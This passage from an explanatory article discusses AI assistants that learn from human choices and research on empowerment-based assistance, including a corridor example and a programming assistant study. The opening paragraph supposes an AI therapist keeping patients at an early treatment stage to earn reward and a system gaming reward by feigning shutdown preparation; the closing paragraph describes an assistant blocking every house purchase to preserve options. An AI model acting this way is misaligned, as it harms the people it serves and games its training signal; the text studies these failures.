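They also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Treatment starts with waiting a minute before washing and builds up to longer waits. If the AI earned reward for each short wait, it could keep patients at that stage, since a cured patient would stop coming. A system whose real goal was to shut down could also earn reward by repeatedly preparing to shut down without ever doing so. The last two examples are hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the three-state case, but they show why learning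 from people's choices requires a model of what those people expect to happen.

### Helping without inferring a goal

An assistant could avoid these errors by not trying to work out what a person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) trains an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, or how much their actions influence what happens later. The assistant learns to predict future states with and without knowing the person's latest action, and it receives a high reward when knowing the action improves the prediction. The method uses contrastive learning, so it needs only a record of what people did and what followed.

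Suppose a woman is in cell 3 of the corridor between two locked doors, and she tries to go left, stay or go right equally often. While the doors are locked, she stays in cell 3 whatever she tries. Unlocking one door raises the information her action gives about her next position from 0 to 0.92 bits, and unlocking both raises it to 1.58 bits. The assistant therefore opens both doors without knowing where she wants to go.

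In simulations, Myers and colleagues' assistant cleared a path for people trapped by blocks and helped them in a cooperative cooking game. It outperformed an earlier empowerment method, especially in more complex surroundings. They also proved that greater influence guarantees a person a certain average reward, if the person acts reasonably well and the possible goals are spread evenly enough.

The last condition matters because the measure depends on what the person does. If the woman always tries to go right, like the agent in the corridor records, her action gives no information even when the doors are open. The assistant then has no reason to help her, even though her purpose is obvious. An assistant that inferred her goal would open the door on the right.

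*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming. Its assistant completes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. This suits programming well because programmers have to spend time reading and correcting suggestions that go too far. In a study, 18 participants preferred the assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time.

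In simulations with several people, *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) found that an assistant that increased one person's empowerment could greatly reduce someone else's influence and reward. An assistant that considered everyone's empowerment together caused less of this harm but was less useful to the person it was meant to help. Using empowerment as the assistant's goal was supposed to avoid questions about values, but how to weigh one person's influence against another's is such a question.

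Empowerment is also usually a means to something else, so an assistant that maximises it can make the same mistake as one that confuses value with reward. Every pound someone saves for a house gives them more choices. An assistant that maximised only those choices could help them save for years, then advise against every house they wanted to buy because spending the savings would reduce their choices.
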